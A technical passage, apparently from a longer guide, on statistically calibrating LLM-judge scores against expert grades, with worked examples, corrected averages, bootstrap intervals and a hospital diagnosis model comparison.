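Another of their experiments shows the shrinkage directly. They used a judge to estimate how often answer A beats answer B in 9,999 pairs, where the true share was about 51%, and deliberately varied A's share of wins in the calibration sample. When A won 30% of the calibration pairs, the estimate was 14 points too low, and when A won 70%, it was 14 points too high. The estimates moved at most about a third of the way from the calibration sample's average to the true share.

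An older correction had almost no bias in the same experiment. It measures how often the judge is right when A is truly better and when B is truly better, then uses those rates to estimate the true share from the judge's verdicts. This assumes that the judge's error rates are the same everywhere, which was true here because the researchers changed only the mix of pairs. The correction is less precise than calibration, with a typical error of 0.032 compared with 0.009 when the calibration sample had the right mix.

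### Intervals that cover the true average

Landesberg and Narayan also checked how often a 95% confidence interval for a system's average contained the true value. Intervals based on raw scores never did. The raw averages were therefore off, but the differences between systems could still be accurate, because an error shared by two systems cancels when one average is subtracted from the other.

Even after calibration, intervals that treated the map as exact were too narrow. With reference scores for 5% of the questions, they contained the true average only 22% of the time. With 1,000 questions, 5% is only 50 reference scores, and uncertainty about the map made up about 90% of the total variance. Refitting the map with one fold left out at a time and widening the intervals accordingly raised coverage to 80%. Coverage reached 95% when the researchers redrew the questions at random, refitted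 the map for each redraw and added the average residual back into the estimate (the next section explains this correction). These figures come from systems for which the map remains valid.

### Moving a map to another task

A map can also fail when the evaluator changes the task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarisation and programming. Each judge stated the probability that an answer was correct. They fitted a map on 24 answers from one task and applied it to 24 answers from another. They did this for 1,176 combinations of judge, answering model and pair of tasks. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

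The main experiment covered 448 of these transfers and used eight small open judges, whose raw Brier score averaged 0.414. *Temperature scaling* is a one-parameter map that divides the log-odds of each probability by a constant.

| Map | Average change in Brier score | Transfers in which the map made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic, fitted on the other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling, fitted on the other task | −0.052 | 34% |
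| Temperature scaling, fitted on the other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Isotonic maps fitted on one task and applied to another helped on average but did harm in a third of transfers. Sixteen labels from the new task helped more than 24 from the old one. Better judges gained less from maps fitted on another task. With four stronger open judges, Platt scaling fitted on another task increased the error in 55% of transfers, while fitting it on 16 labels from the new task still helped.

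Studying the judge's scores more closely cannot replace collecting labels on the new task. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two hypothetical tasks on which the judge gives every answer the same score. On one task a quarter of the answers are correct, and on the other three quarters are. Any method that uses only the scores must produce the same probability for both tasks, so it will be wrong by at least 0.25 on one of them. For the same reason, the evaluator cannot determine the average residual of a new model such as GPT-5.1 from its raw scores alone, however many there are.

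They also tried to detect bad transfers from the difference in accuracy between tasks. This difference predicted harm poorly, with a correlation of 0.25 that fell to 0.09 when a second model wrote the answers. A formal test based on it caught only 13% of bad maps, even with 1,024 labels. They conclude that the labels are better used to fit a new map.

These results probably overstate the danger for someone comparing models on a single task. Every transfer was between tasks, and a new task can change a judge's behaviour more than a new model does. Also, 24 yes-or-no labels are very few to fit an isotonic map.

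### When the residuals differ

The best protection is to draw the calibration sample from the models in the comparison, with enough outputs from each to estimate that model's average residual. Landesberg and Narayan suggest 50 to 200 reference scores per model. In the hospital study, 50 panel grades for each of the four missing models would have required 200 more grades. Bassett and colleagues estimate that a panel costs about $40 per case, so the extra grades would have cost about $8,000, and probably less because the panels had already diagnosed the cases.

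Passing the test is weak evidence when the margin between two models is small. If residuals have a standard deviation of one point, the average residual from 100 reference scores has a 95% interval of about ±0.2. A model whose true average residual is 0.2 would pass about half the time, even though 0.2 is several times the calibrated gap between the top six hospital models. The evaluator should therefore compare the margin between two models with the interval for the difference between their average residuals. A model can also pass on average while the map overrates its worst outputs and underrates its best, so anyone counting dangerous answers should check the residuals at low scores separately.

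If residuals differ between models, the evaluator can look for a measurable cause, such as output length, and include it in the map. If none turns up, the evaluator can refit the map using outputs from the model it doesn't fit, or correct only that model's average score if there are only a few dozen reference scores.

When there are too few reference scores for any of this, Landesberg and Narayan recommend withholding the model's average and reporting only its rank. They recommend the same when more than 5% of a model's raw scores fall outside the range of the calibration sample and the map is flat at its ends. A rank is safe to report when the margin is much larger than any plausible difference in residuals, as it was for the misleading system. When two models are close, the error that makes their averages unreliable can also reverse their order, so the evaluator should withhold the ranking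 too.

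## Combining calibrated scores with reference scores for each model

The reference scores that test a calibration map can also correct the averages it produces. The judge still scores every output, and experts grade a random subset of each model's outputs. For model A,

corrected average = average judge score over all of A's outputs + average of (reference score − judge score) over A's graded outputs.

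The second term estimates A's average residual if the judge scores are calibrated and its offset if they are raw. Survey statisticians have used this kind of estimator since the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers reintroduced it in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. The 2023 version averages the judge's scores over the ungraded outputs only, which Van der Laan and van der Laan show is generally less precise than averaging over all outputs.

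### Why raw and calibrated scores are both unbiased

Suppose a model has only four outputs, and the experts grade one of them, chosen at random. The judge's raw scores are 1, 2, 4 and 5, which average 3. The experts would have given 3, 3, 4 and 5, so the correct average is 3.75. The map from the worked example, fitted on other outputs, turns the raw scores into 2.6, 3.2, 3.855 and 4.6, which average 3.56. If the experts grade the first output, the corrected average is 3 + (3 − 1) = 5 with raw scores and 3.56 + (3 − 2.6) = 3.96 with calibrated ones. The last column uses a deliberately bad judge that reverses the scale, giving 5 for 1 and 1 for 5.

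| Output the experts grade | Expert grade alone | Corrected, raw scores | Corrected, calibrated scores | Corrected, reversed scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (raw 1, expert 3) | 3 | 5 | 3.96 | 1 |
| Second (raw 2, expert 3) | 3 | 4 | 3.36 | 2 |
| Third (raw 4, expert 4) | 4 | 3 | 3.71 | 5 |
| Fourth (raw 5, expert 5) | 5 | 3 | 3.96 | 7 |
| Average | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

All four methods are right on average, even the one with the reversed judge. The experts grade a random subset of the outputs, so the judge's average score on that subset differs from its average on all the outputs only by chance. The formula adds one and subtracts the other, so on average they cancel and leave the average reference score. This works for any score fixed before the experts grade the subset and does not require transport.

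The methods differ in how far a single estimate can miss. The calibrated estimates range from 3.36 to 3.96. The raw estimates range from 3 to 5, which is no better than using the expert's grade alone, and the reversed estimates range from 1 to 7.

### How calibration affects precision

If experts grade n of a model's outputs, and these are a share ρ of all its outputs, the variance of the corrected average is about

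[ρ × variance of reference scores + (1 − ρ) × variance of (reference score − judge score)] / n.

When the judge scores far more outputs than the experts do, ρ is close to zero and only the second variance matters. Adding a constant to every judge score does not change that variance, so the judge's overall strictness does not affect precision, although the size of the steps does.

The 100 outputs in the worked example show how much is at stake. Suppose a new model's outputs have the same mix of raw and reference scores, and experts grade 50 of them:

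| Scores used | Standard deviation of the differences | Standard error with 50 grades | Grades needed to match 50 expert grades alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | 1.01 | 0.14 | 50 |
| Raw | 1.10 | 0.16 | 60 |
| Linear calibration | 0.88 | 0.12 | 38 |
| Isotonic calibration | 0.86 | 0.12 | 36 |

The evaluator would do better to ignore the judge than to use its raw scores. This judge's scores vary more than its agreement with the experts justifies, so subtracting them adds more noise than it removes. The scores become useful after either calibration.

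With the correction, the choice between raw and calibrated margins in the hospital study would matter little, because both would estimate the panels' margin without bias. The study still could not determine which of the top models is best, because with 50 panel grades for each model, the margin between two models would have a standard error of about 0.2, and the top six models are only 0.16 apart on raw S4.

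### Isotonic and linear calibration

Van der Laan and van der Laan prove that, in large samples, isotonic calibration gives a corrected average with the smallest variance that any never-decreasing transformation of the judge's scores can achieve. This is because the variance depends on how much the experts' reference scores differ from the transformed judge scores, ignoring any constant difference, and isotonic regression has the smallest squared error among never-decreasing transformations. These transformations include leaving the scores unchanged and giving every output the same score, which amounts to using the reference scores alone. Isotonic calibration therefore cannot do worse than either once there are enough reference scores.

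The same argument applies to linear calibration. *PPI++*, a tuned version of prediction-powered inference, multiplies every judge score by a number λ, chosen to minimise the estimated variance. The best λ is the slope of the least-squares line from judge scores to reference scores, which is 0.42 in the example. Linear calibration uses the same slope and adds an intercept, which cancels in the corrected average. The two methods are therefore equivalent in large samples.

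The standard software for PPI++ limits λ to between 0 and 1, which makes estimates less precise when the judge's scores need to be multiplied by more than 1. On three datasets about forests, galaxies and incomes, van der Laan and van der Laan found that removing the limit reduced the error in 29 of 30 comparisons.

Isotonic calibration's advantage over linear calibration depends on how curved the relationship between grading scores and reference scores is, and it may be small even when the curve is strong. In one simulation, the researchers distorted the grading scores with an S-shaped curve. With 400 reference scores, the typical error was between 0.0164 and 0.0166 for the linear, isotonic and smooth-curve methods, compared with 0.0175 for the distorted scores.

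### Using the same labels twice

The corrected average is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the score is fixed, but a map fitted on the graded outputs depends on their grades. If the evaluator fits a separate isotonic map for model A on A's graded outputs, the residuals on those outputs average exactly zero, so the corrected average equals the average calibrated score.

The result can still be a good estimate, since the bias becomes negligible as the number of labels grows. With few labels, the main danger is understating the uncertainty. Suppose a judge gives different scores to five outputs that experts have also graded, and the experts' grades happen to rise in the same order as the scores. The isotonic map then reproduces all five grades, so every residual is zero and the residuals add nothing to the uncertainty calculated with the usual formula.

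In van der Laan and van der Laan's simulations with 20 labels, intervals that should have contained the true average 95% of the time did so only 81% to 87% of the time after isotonic calibration. Leaving each graded output out of the fit used to calculate its own residual raised this to between 90% and 93%, but it also widened the intervals and usually made the isotonic estimates slightly less accurate.

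When several models are being evaluated, the evaluator can also fit the map on the other models' graded outputs and use A's grades only to correct A's average. The map then does not depend on the grades used for that correction, provided that the two steps use different questions. If the map fits A poorly, A's average will be less precise but still unbiased.

### Ranking eight models

Most of these results concern a single model's average. Van der Laan and van der Laan also tested whether the correction helps rank models, using a public set of human votes between pairs of responses. They ranked eight models by win share, the fraction of comparisons a model wins, counting ties as half a win. The scores came from several reward models, networks trained to predict human preferences. The researchers repeatedly hid most of the votes, estimated each model's win share from the rest, and compared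 the resulting ranking with the one based on all the votes.

| Votes used per model | Result | Corrected, raw scores | Corrected, linear calibration | Votes alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Spearman correlation | 0.268 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 25 | Best model identified | 21.6% | 34.4% | 31.5% |
| 100 | Spearman correlation | 0.468 | 0.846 | 0.846 |
| 100 | Best model identified | 28.5% | 48.2% | 48.5% |
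| 400 | Spearman correlation | 0.631 | 0.941 | 0.940 |
| 400 | Best model identified | 43.9% | 64.6% | 62.5% |

Linear calibration ranked the models far better than raw scores did, but barely better than the votes alone. With 400 votes per model, it found the best model 2.1 percentage points more often than the votes did, and its rank correlation was 0.001 higher. With 25 votes per model, its rank correlation was slightly lower than that of the votes.

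The ranking table doesn't list isotonic calibration separately, but it includes an automatic method that chooses between raw scores and linear, smooth-curve and isotonic calibration. This method did about as well as linear calibration at every sample size. Isotonic calibration gave slightly less precise estimates of the win shares themselves than linear calibration did. This doesn't contradict the theorem in favour of isotonic calibration, which is about large samples.

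The poor result for raw scores is weak evidence about ordinary judges that grade from 1 to 5, because it came from reward models, whose scores have no fixed scale. Some of these scores had a far wider spread than the votes, which count as 0, 0.5 or 1, and subtracting such scores adds much noise. With 100 votes, the average squared error in a win share was 0.44 with raw scores and 0.0014 with the votes alone. Both estimates were unbiased. The experiment did not rank the models by their uncorrected raw averages, which would have avoided this noise, so it does not show that calibrated averages rank models better than raw averages.

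When the best model was missed, the one chosen instead was usually nearly as good. With 100 votes per model, linear calibration picked the wrong model more than half the time, but the chosen model's true win share was on average only 0.7 percentage points below that of the best model.

### How many labels a judge can save

The gain over the votes alone was small because the reward models predicted single votes poorly. With a well-fitted line and few graded outputs, using the judge reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between judge and reference scores on that model's outputs. The reduction is 23% for a correlation of 0.48, as in the example above, and about half for a correlation of 0.7.

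With 100 votes per model in the benchmark of human votes, linear calibration saved 3.1% of the labels and isotonic calibration saved 2.4%. A saving of 3% corresponds to a correlation of less than 0.2. On questions with objectively correct answers, linear calibration saved 10.1% and isotonic calibration saved 8.9%.

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) reports a larger gain in product search at Amazon. It uses isotonic calibration inside PPI++ to estimate the share of relevant products among the top four search results. With human grades alone, for 30 queries, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's scores for 300 more queries reduced it to 3.45. Reaching that standard error with human grades alone would have taken about 50 queries.

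When the judge scored 60,000 queries, the standard error was back at 4.45, although scoring more queries should not remove the gain. Divekar and Majumder estimated these errors from only 50 random draws, so chance could explain much of the difference. They also fitted the isotonic map on the same 30 queries they used for the correction. In a later test on a live shop, with 100 graded queries and about 8,400 ungraded ones, they used their method to pick the best of three versions of the search system, and an experiment with real customers confirmed the choice.

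Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge is no better than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

A simple example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. The judge answers the same questions, also gets 90 right, and marks the model's answer correct whenever the two agree. If the judge and the model make the same ten mistakes, the judge passes every answer, and using it saves no labels. In the best case, their mistakes never overlap, so the judge catches all ten of the model's errors but also rejects ten correct answers. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is then 0.44, so using it saves at most 44% of the labels. If both were right 99% of the time, the maximum saving would be just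 under 50%.

The savings Dorner and colleagues measured were even smaller than the limit allows. The limit matters most for new models, which are often better than any available judge. It may not apply when the judge has an answer key, as in the hospital study, where a jury of older models could still grade GPT-5.1 accurately.

### Correcting yes-or-no verdicts

When the judge only passes or fails each output, the evaluator can use the older correction that Landesberg and Narayan compared with calibration, which relies on the judge's two error rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly good outputs that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of truly bad outputs that it fails. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, build on a formula from 1978:

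corrected pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9 and the specificity 0.7. If half of a model's outputs are good, the judge passes 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60% of them, and the formula corrects this to (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 50%. If 80% of another model's outputs are good, the judge passes 78%. The judge's pass rates therefore differ by 18 points when the true difference between the models is 30.

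If both models have the same error rates, the correction multiplies every margin by the same factor and leaves the order unchanged. It can change the order only if the evaluator estimates the rates separately for each model. Lee and colleagues did this with votes from Chatbot Arena and found that the corrected win rates recovered the human ranking better where the raw verdicts had distorted it.

The formula suits a judge like the noisy one in the earlier example, which treats equally good outputs the same way in every sample. A calibration map instead assumes that outputs with the same judge score are equally good on average. The difference matters when an evaluator uses labels from other models' outputs. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, half of the test outputs were good, while the share in the calibration sample ranged from 25% to 75%. With the error rates above, the prediction-powered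 estimate rises from 40% to 60% as that share rises, while the sensitivity and specificity correction stays at 50%. Both methods work if the labels come from a random sample of the model's own outputs.

The correction makes the estimates less precise, because dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the random error and the two error rates are themselves uncertain. With GPT-4.1-mini judging six models on Chatbot Arena, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate similar models.

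The corrected verdicts can be less precise than the human labels alone. If half the outputs are good and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the judge to help. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none met their condition for improving precision at any pass rate, though stronger judges came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where it agreed with people more often. PPI++ avoids this problem in large samples because it can reduce λ towards zero when the judge is unhelpful.

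The method extends to more than two grades by replacing the two error rates with a table of how often the judge gives each grade for each true grade. On a five-point scale, this table has 20 separate rates to estimate, far too many for a sample of 100. Lee and colleagues also suggest estimating the rates separately for short and long answers when length affects the judge's grading. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead estimates the pass rate by maximum likelihood, with constraints on the judge's error rates.

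### Modelling how judges differ from people

Bridge, the statistical model by Maia Polo and colleagues, explains the judge's errors as well as correcting them. Human graders turn an output's hidden quality into a grade using a set of cut-off points, while the judge has its own cut-offs and a distorted version of the quality:

judge's hidden score = β × human hidden score + γ × features of the output.

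The features can include length, formatting or tone. The evaluator fits the model in three steps:

1. Find the probability that the judge gives each possible grade, either from its output probabilities or by asking it many times.
2. Convert these probabilities into one continuous judge score for each output.
3. Use that score and the features to predict the human grades, with a form of logistic regression for ordered grades.

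Because the model uses the judge's probability for each grade, it can distinguish a clear 4 from a 4 that was nearly a 3. An isotonic map fitted to whole-number grades gives both the same calibrated score. However, reading the probabilities directly prevents the judge from reasoning before it grades, and estimating them by asking the judge repeatedly multiplies the number of judge calls.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method with six judges on BiGGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. It predicted human ratings more accurately than the judges' own probabilities did, even without any features. The method also tests whether γ is zero for a given feature, meaning whether that feature shifts the judge's grades relative to human ones. An evaluator could include the identity of the evaluated model as a feature to test whether the judge is stricter on one model than another.

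These predictions rest on assumptions, such as a straight-line effect of each feature. Even if the assumptions are wrong, an evaluator can use the predictions as the judge scores in the corrected average. Expert grades on a random sample of each model's outputs then remove the bias, as they do for any other fixed score.

Correcting for features such as length needs care, because people may value them too. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human grades, longer summaries tended to get higher human grades, with a correlation of 0.79. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that removing the effect of length made it harder to identify the best of these summaries. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt, removing it also reduced the share of the top two answers that the method recovered, from 58% to 52%. Bridge estimates the effect of length relative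 to human grades, so it should not remove any preference for length that the judge and the human graders share equally.

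## Deciding whether a small difference is real

Calibration halved the gaps between the hospital models, but that alone does not make the calibrated ranking less certain than the raw one. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of a margin relative to its *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance. A straight-line map multiplies both the margins and the spread of the scores by its slope, so the standard error changes by the same factor as the margin. If the slope is 0.5, a raw margin of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05 becomes a margin of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.025, and both margins are two standard errors from zero.

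A curved or stepped map can raise or lower this ratio. The table applies the map from the worked example (2.6, 3.2, 3.855, 3.855 and 4.6) to two invented pairs of models. Each model has 300 outputs, the samples are independent, and we treat the map as exact for now.

| Pair | Shares of 2s, 3s and 4s | Raw margin | In standard errors | Calibrated margin | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
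| H over J | H: 10%, 45%, 45%; J: 20%, 40%, 40% | 0.15 | 2.6 | 0.066 | 3.5 |
| K over L | K: 10%, 35%, 55%; L: 12%, 48%, 40% | 0.17 | 3.1 | 0.013 | 0.8 |

H leads J mainly because it has fewer scores of 2. The calibration map keeps that difference but gives 3s and 4s the same value. This removes the variation between 3s and 4s, so the evidence for H's lead gets stronger even though the margin falls by more than half. K leads L mainly because it has 4s where L has 3s, and the map removes that difference.

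### Where the error comes from

A margin between two calibrated averages has at least five sources of error:

| Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Which cases the evaluator sampled | More cases, and the same cases for both models |
| Randomness in the models' answers and the judge's scores | Several answers per case, graded several times |
| The fitted map | More reference scores |
| Average residuals that differ between models | Reference scores for each model |
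| Errors in the reference | Better answer keys and more graders |

The usual standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across cases, covers only the first two rows. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two by splitting the variance of a model's scores into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise when both models answered the same questions, so repeated answers are often worth collecting.

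The hospital study has one answer per model and case, and its judges' scores vary slightly when they grade the same answer again. The repeated gradings by Rouillard and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of about 0.23 for the jury's diagnosis score. This variation alone gives the margin between two models over 300 cases a standard error of about 0.02. The spread across cases already includes this grading error, so an evaluator should not add it again. The error is still large compared with the raw margin of 0.03 between the third and sixth models.

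### Comparing models on the same cases

Two models usually find the same cases hard. If both answer the same n cases, their scores have the same standard deviation σ, and r is the correlation between their scores, then

standard error of the margin = σ × √(2(1 − r) / n).

If the two models are tested on different cases, r is zero. Wang gives an example from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the answers by problem lowers this to 8 points. Pairing them and averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

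Bassett and colleagues put the 95% uncertainty of a hospital model's average at about 3%, which implies a standard error of about 0.05. If two models' scores were independent, the margin between their averages would have a standard error of 0.07. But the models' S4 scores correlated at about 0.59 across cases, so the paired standard error is closer to 0.045. With the paired figure, GPT-5.1's raw lead of 0.09 over Gemini 3 Pro is about 2.0 standard errors instead of 1.3, and a margin of 0.03 is still less than one. These figures are rough and leave out the last three rows of the table of errors.

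### Refitting the map

The evaluator can include the map's uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw as many cases as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all models' scores on a case together.
2. Draw a new calibration sample in the same way.
3. Refit the calibration map, or all the maps if there are several.
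4. Apply the new maps to the redrawn cases and record the margin.
5. Repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the recorded margins is the interval.

If the calibration sample consists of separate cases, the evaluator should redraw the two samples separately, as in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). In the hospital study, both samples cover the same 300 cases, so steps 1 and 2 become a single draw, and each drawn case keeps its panel grades and all ten models' scores. The bootstrap in *Causal Judge Evaluation* likewise redraws whole questions and repeats any draw that contains too few reference scores to fit a map.

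This procedure accounts for the first three sources of error. It accounts for differences in residuals only if every model has reference scores and the evaluator adds the average residual back in each redraw, as in the corrected averages of the previous section.

Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow in small studies. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found this for most bootstrap intervals in simulations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo recommends using other intervals at that size and reporting no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

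### Why map errors partly cancel

Both models pass through the same map, so an error that raises every calibrated score equally has no effect on their margin. An error at one raw score matters only to the extent that one model receives that score more often than the other:

error in the margin = Σₛ (A's share of score s − B's share of score s) × (error of the map at s).

In the earlier reversal example, if reference scores vary by 0.85 points within each raw score, the map's uncertainty gives model D's calibrated average a standard error of 0.10 and model E's one of 0.09. If those errors were independent, the margin between the two models would have a standard error of 0.13. It is only 0.03 because both errors come from the same map and mostly cancel.

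That standard error is still half of D's calibrated lead of 0.06, and it is too low because it assumes that isotonic regression would merge the 3s and 4s in every calibration sample. In samples where the two scores stay separate, the standard error is nearer 0.05, because E has many more 4s than D and far fewer 3s. The refitting bootstrap includes both kinds of sample, which is the main reason to refit the map instead of calculating its error by formula.

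### Errors that do not cancel

Fiedler shows what happens when the judge treats two models differently. The test uses MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with known answers, so the true margin is available. Mistral Large judged whether answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were correct. These are Gemma's leads, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | +0.048 | +0.003 |
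| Raw verdicts | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) |
| One shared correction for both models | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) |
| Prediction-powered estimate with labels for each model | +0.149 (+0.059 to +0.237) | −0.009 (−0.084 to +0.059) |

In biology, the raw verdicts and the shared correction both wrongly put Qwen ahead of Gemma, with intervals that exclude zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where guessing gives 1. The estimate with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead.

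The shared correction uses the sensitivity and specificity formula from the previous section, which magnifies errors when the judge is weak. An isotonic map would instead shrink the margin. Because a yes-or-no verdict has only two values, any increasing map is a straight line, so it would shrink the margin and its standard error by the same factor. The margin would therefore be just as many standard errors on the wrong side of zero. Refitting the map in each redraw would hardly help, because its slope would nearly always be positive, leaving the margin's sign unchanged.

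The mathematics result is closer to the case of the top hospital models. In mathematics, the two models are practically tied, and the difference in judge quality between them could be due to chance, but the raw verdicts still gave Qwen a significant lead. Checking judge quality on each model can therefore show no clear difference even when the remaining bias is large enough to put one of two nearly tied models ahead.

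Raw scores can produce false positives even when the judge agrees closely with human graders. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point grades, tests on raw judge scores produced the most false positives when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect agreement. This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a judge's scores have little random noise. Straight-line calibration would not remove these false positives, because it does not change the ratio of the margin to its standard error.

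### How many reference scores a small margin needs

Suppose the judge has graded so many outputs that its own averages are nearly exact, and experts grade n randomly chosen outputs from each model to estimate the average residuals. If residuals have a standard deviation of one point and the two samples are independent, the corrected margin has a standard error of √(2/n). For a margin m to equal two standard errors, the evaluator needs

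n = 8 / m².

Grading both models on the same cases reduces this to 8(1 − r) / m², where r is now the correlation between the two models' residuals.

| Margin | Reference scores per model, independent samples | Same cases, r = 0.5 | Same cases, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8,900 | 4,400 | 1,800 |
| 0.09 | 990 | 490 | 200 |
| 0.25 | 130 | 64 | 26 |

GPT-5.1 leads Gemini 3 Pro on S4 by 0.09 before calibration and 0.03 after. If the panels would have given the smaller lead, confirming it would take nine times as many grades as confirming the larger one. The study was far too small to confirm either lead, with 330 panel grades spread over 23 models and the ward doctors. At Bassett and colleagues' estimate of $40 a case, 8,900 cases would cost about $356,000, and the researchers had records for only 539 patients.

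The table also makes a real difference look easier to detect than it is. When the true margin is exactly two standard errors, random error puts the estimate below that threshold half the time. Raising the chance of exceeding the threshold to 80% takes about twice as many reference scores.

Residuals from the same case should correlate, because a panel that is strict about one diagnosis is probably strict about another for the same patient. The hospital data cannot show how strongly, since each panel graded only one model's diagnosis per case. Having each panel grade both leading models' diagnoses on every case it reviews would make the correlation measurable. This might add little work, because the panel has to study the patient's records only once.

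The evaluator also has to divide the budget between reference scores and judge scores. *Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends buying more reference scores if they account for a larger share of the variance than of the spending.

In that benchmark, with 1,000 questions and 50 reference scores, calibration accounted for about 90% of the variance, or 9 times as much as everything else. A reference score cost 16 times as much as a judge score, so spending on reference scores was only 50 × 16 / 1,000 = 0.8 times spending on judge scores. More reference scores would clearly have been the better purchase. For a fixed number of reference scores, having the judge grade more questions also worked better in the benchmark than concentrating the labels on a small set.

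### When the reference is wrong

The label budget assumes that the experts' average is correct, but two checks in the hospital study suggest that the panels' grades and diagnoses were both fallible.

One check is the regrading of 30 diagnoses by second panels, described earlier. The rank correlations between their grades and the first panels' ranged from 0.11 for the list of alternatives to 0.40 for the diagnosis, and only the interval for the diagnosis excludes zero. The second panels also graded lower on average, by 0.67 points for reasoning and by smaller amounts on the other dimensions, where the differences may be due to chance. Like the jury, the second panels did not see the patients' records, so some of the jury's strictness may come from missing information. A map fitted to the second panels' grades would probably have raised the jury's scores by less.

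A shared difference in strictness cancels from the margins, but random disagreement widens the residuals. If both panels were equally noisy, the errors Rouillard and colleagues report imply that a single panel's grade is typically off by about 1.0 points for the diagnosis and 1.3 for safety. That is as large as the entire residual spread after calibration, which would mean the jury made no errors of its own. The second panels were therefore probably noisier than the first, or the 30 diagnoses were unrepresentative. Much of the residual spread probably still comes from the panels, and a better jury could not remove that part. For estimating a model's average, money is better spent on grading a new output than on grading the same one twice, because a new output also reduces sampling error.

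The other check concerned the answer key. The two most senior panels reconsidered 20 cases in which the models had disagreed most with the original panels. They saw both sets of diagnoses and gave their own. The jury then graded everyone against the seniors' diagnoses, using raw S3:

| Source of diagnosis | Average S3 | Probability of beating the original panels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.29 | 97.6% |
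| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 3.22 | 97.4% |
| o3 | 3.09 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.95 | 86.4% |
| Original panels | 2.57 | – |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.48 | 39.8% |
| Ward doctors | 2.25 | 15.0% |

Nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels, but only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had a probability above 95% of outscoring them. The researchers chose these cases because the models and panels disagreed, so the result is weak evidence about the other 280. Seeing the models' diagnoses may also have influenced the senior panels.

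Even a few mistakes in the answer key can matter when models score close together. If one mistake lowers a model's score on a case by four points and leaves its rival's unchanged, the raw margin moves by 4/300, or 0.013. Three such mistakes move it by 0.04, more than the raw S4 gap between the third and sixth models. On the 20 disputed cases, o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.14 when graded against the seniors' diagnoses, although it trails by 0.05 on raw S3 over all the cases each model diagnosed. Twenty cases are too few to establish which model is better, but they show that the choice of answer key can matter as much as the choice between raw and calibrated scores.

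The panel's mistakes carry over into the calibrated scores, and collecting more grades only narrows the interval around the wrong value. The residual check can miss these mistakes, because when a model gives the right diagnosis but the panel's key is wrong, the panel and the jury both mark the model down and the residual can be close to zero. Finding these cases requires a new diagnosis from someone else, ideally someone who hasn't seen the earlier ones and who diagnoses a random sample of cases as well as the disputed ones.

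### Missing outputs

A paired comparison requires outputs from both models on the same cases, but the Claude models returned diagnoses for only about 65% of them. On the 195 cases that all ten models diagnosed, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rises from sixth to third on calibrated S4, and its gap with GPT-5.1 narrows from 0.07 to 0.04.

Shared cases are the right basis for comparing the quality of two models' answers when both respond. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also uses shared cases, though its data were missing for a different reason. Content filters had refused different prompts under different grading instructions, so the study recalculated accuracy on the 1,710 examples that all four main conditions had completed.

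A hospital may care more about how useful a model is across all its patients, including those for whom it returns no diagnosis. Bassett and colleagues chose not to penalise missing diagnoses because the limits on images will probably loosen. If each missing diagnosis counted as a 1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's raw S4 would fall from 3.27 to about 2.5. GPT-5.1's lead over Gemini 3 Pro would fall from 0.09 to 0.01, even though GPT-5.1 gave no diagnosis in only 12 of the 300 cases. The evaluator should therefore decide how to treat missing outputs before seeing the scores.

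### Many comparisons and uncertain ranks

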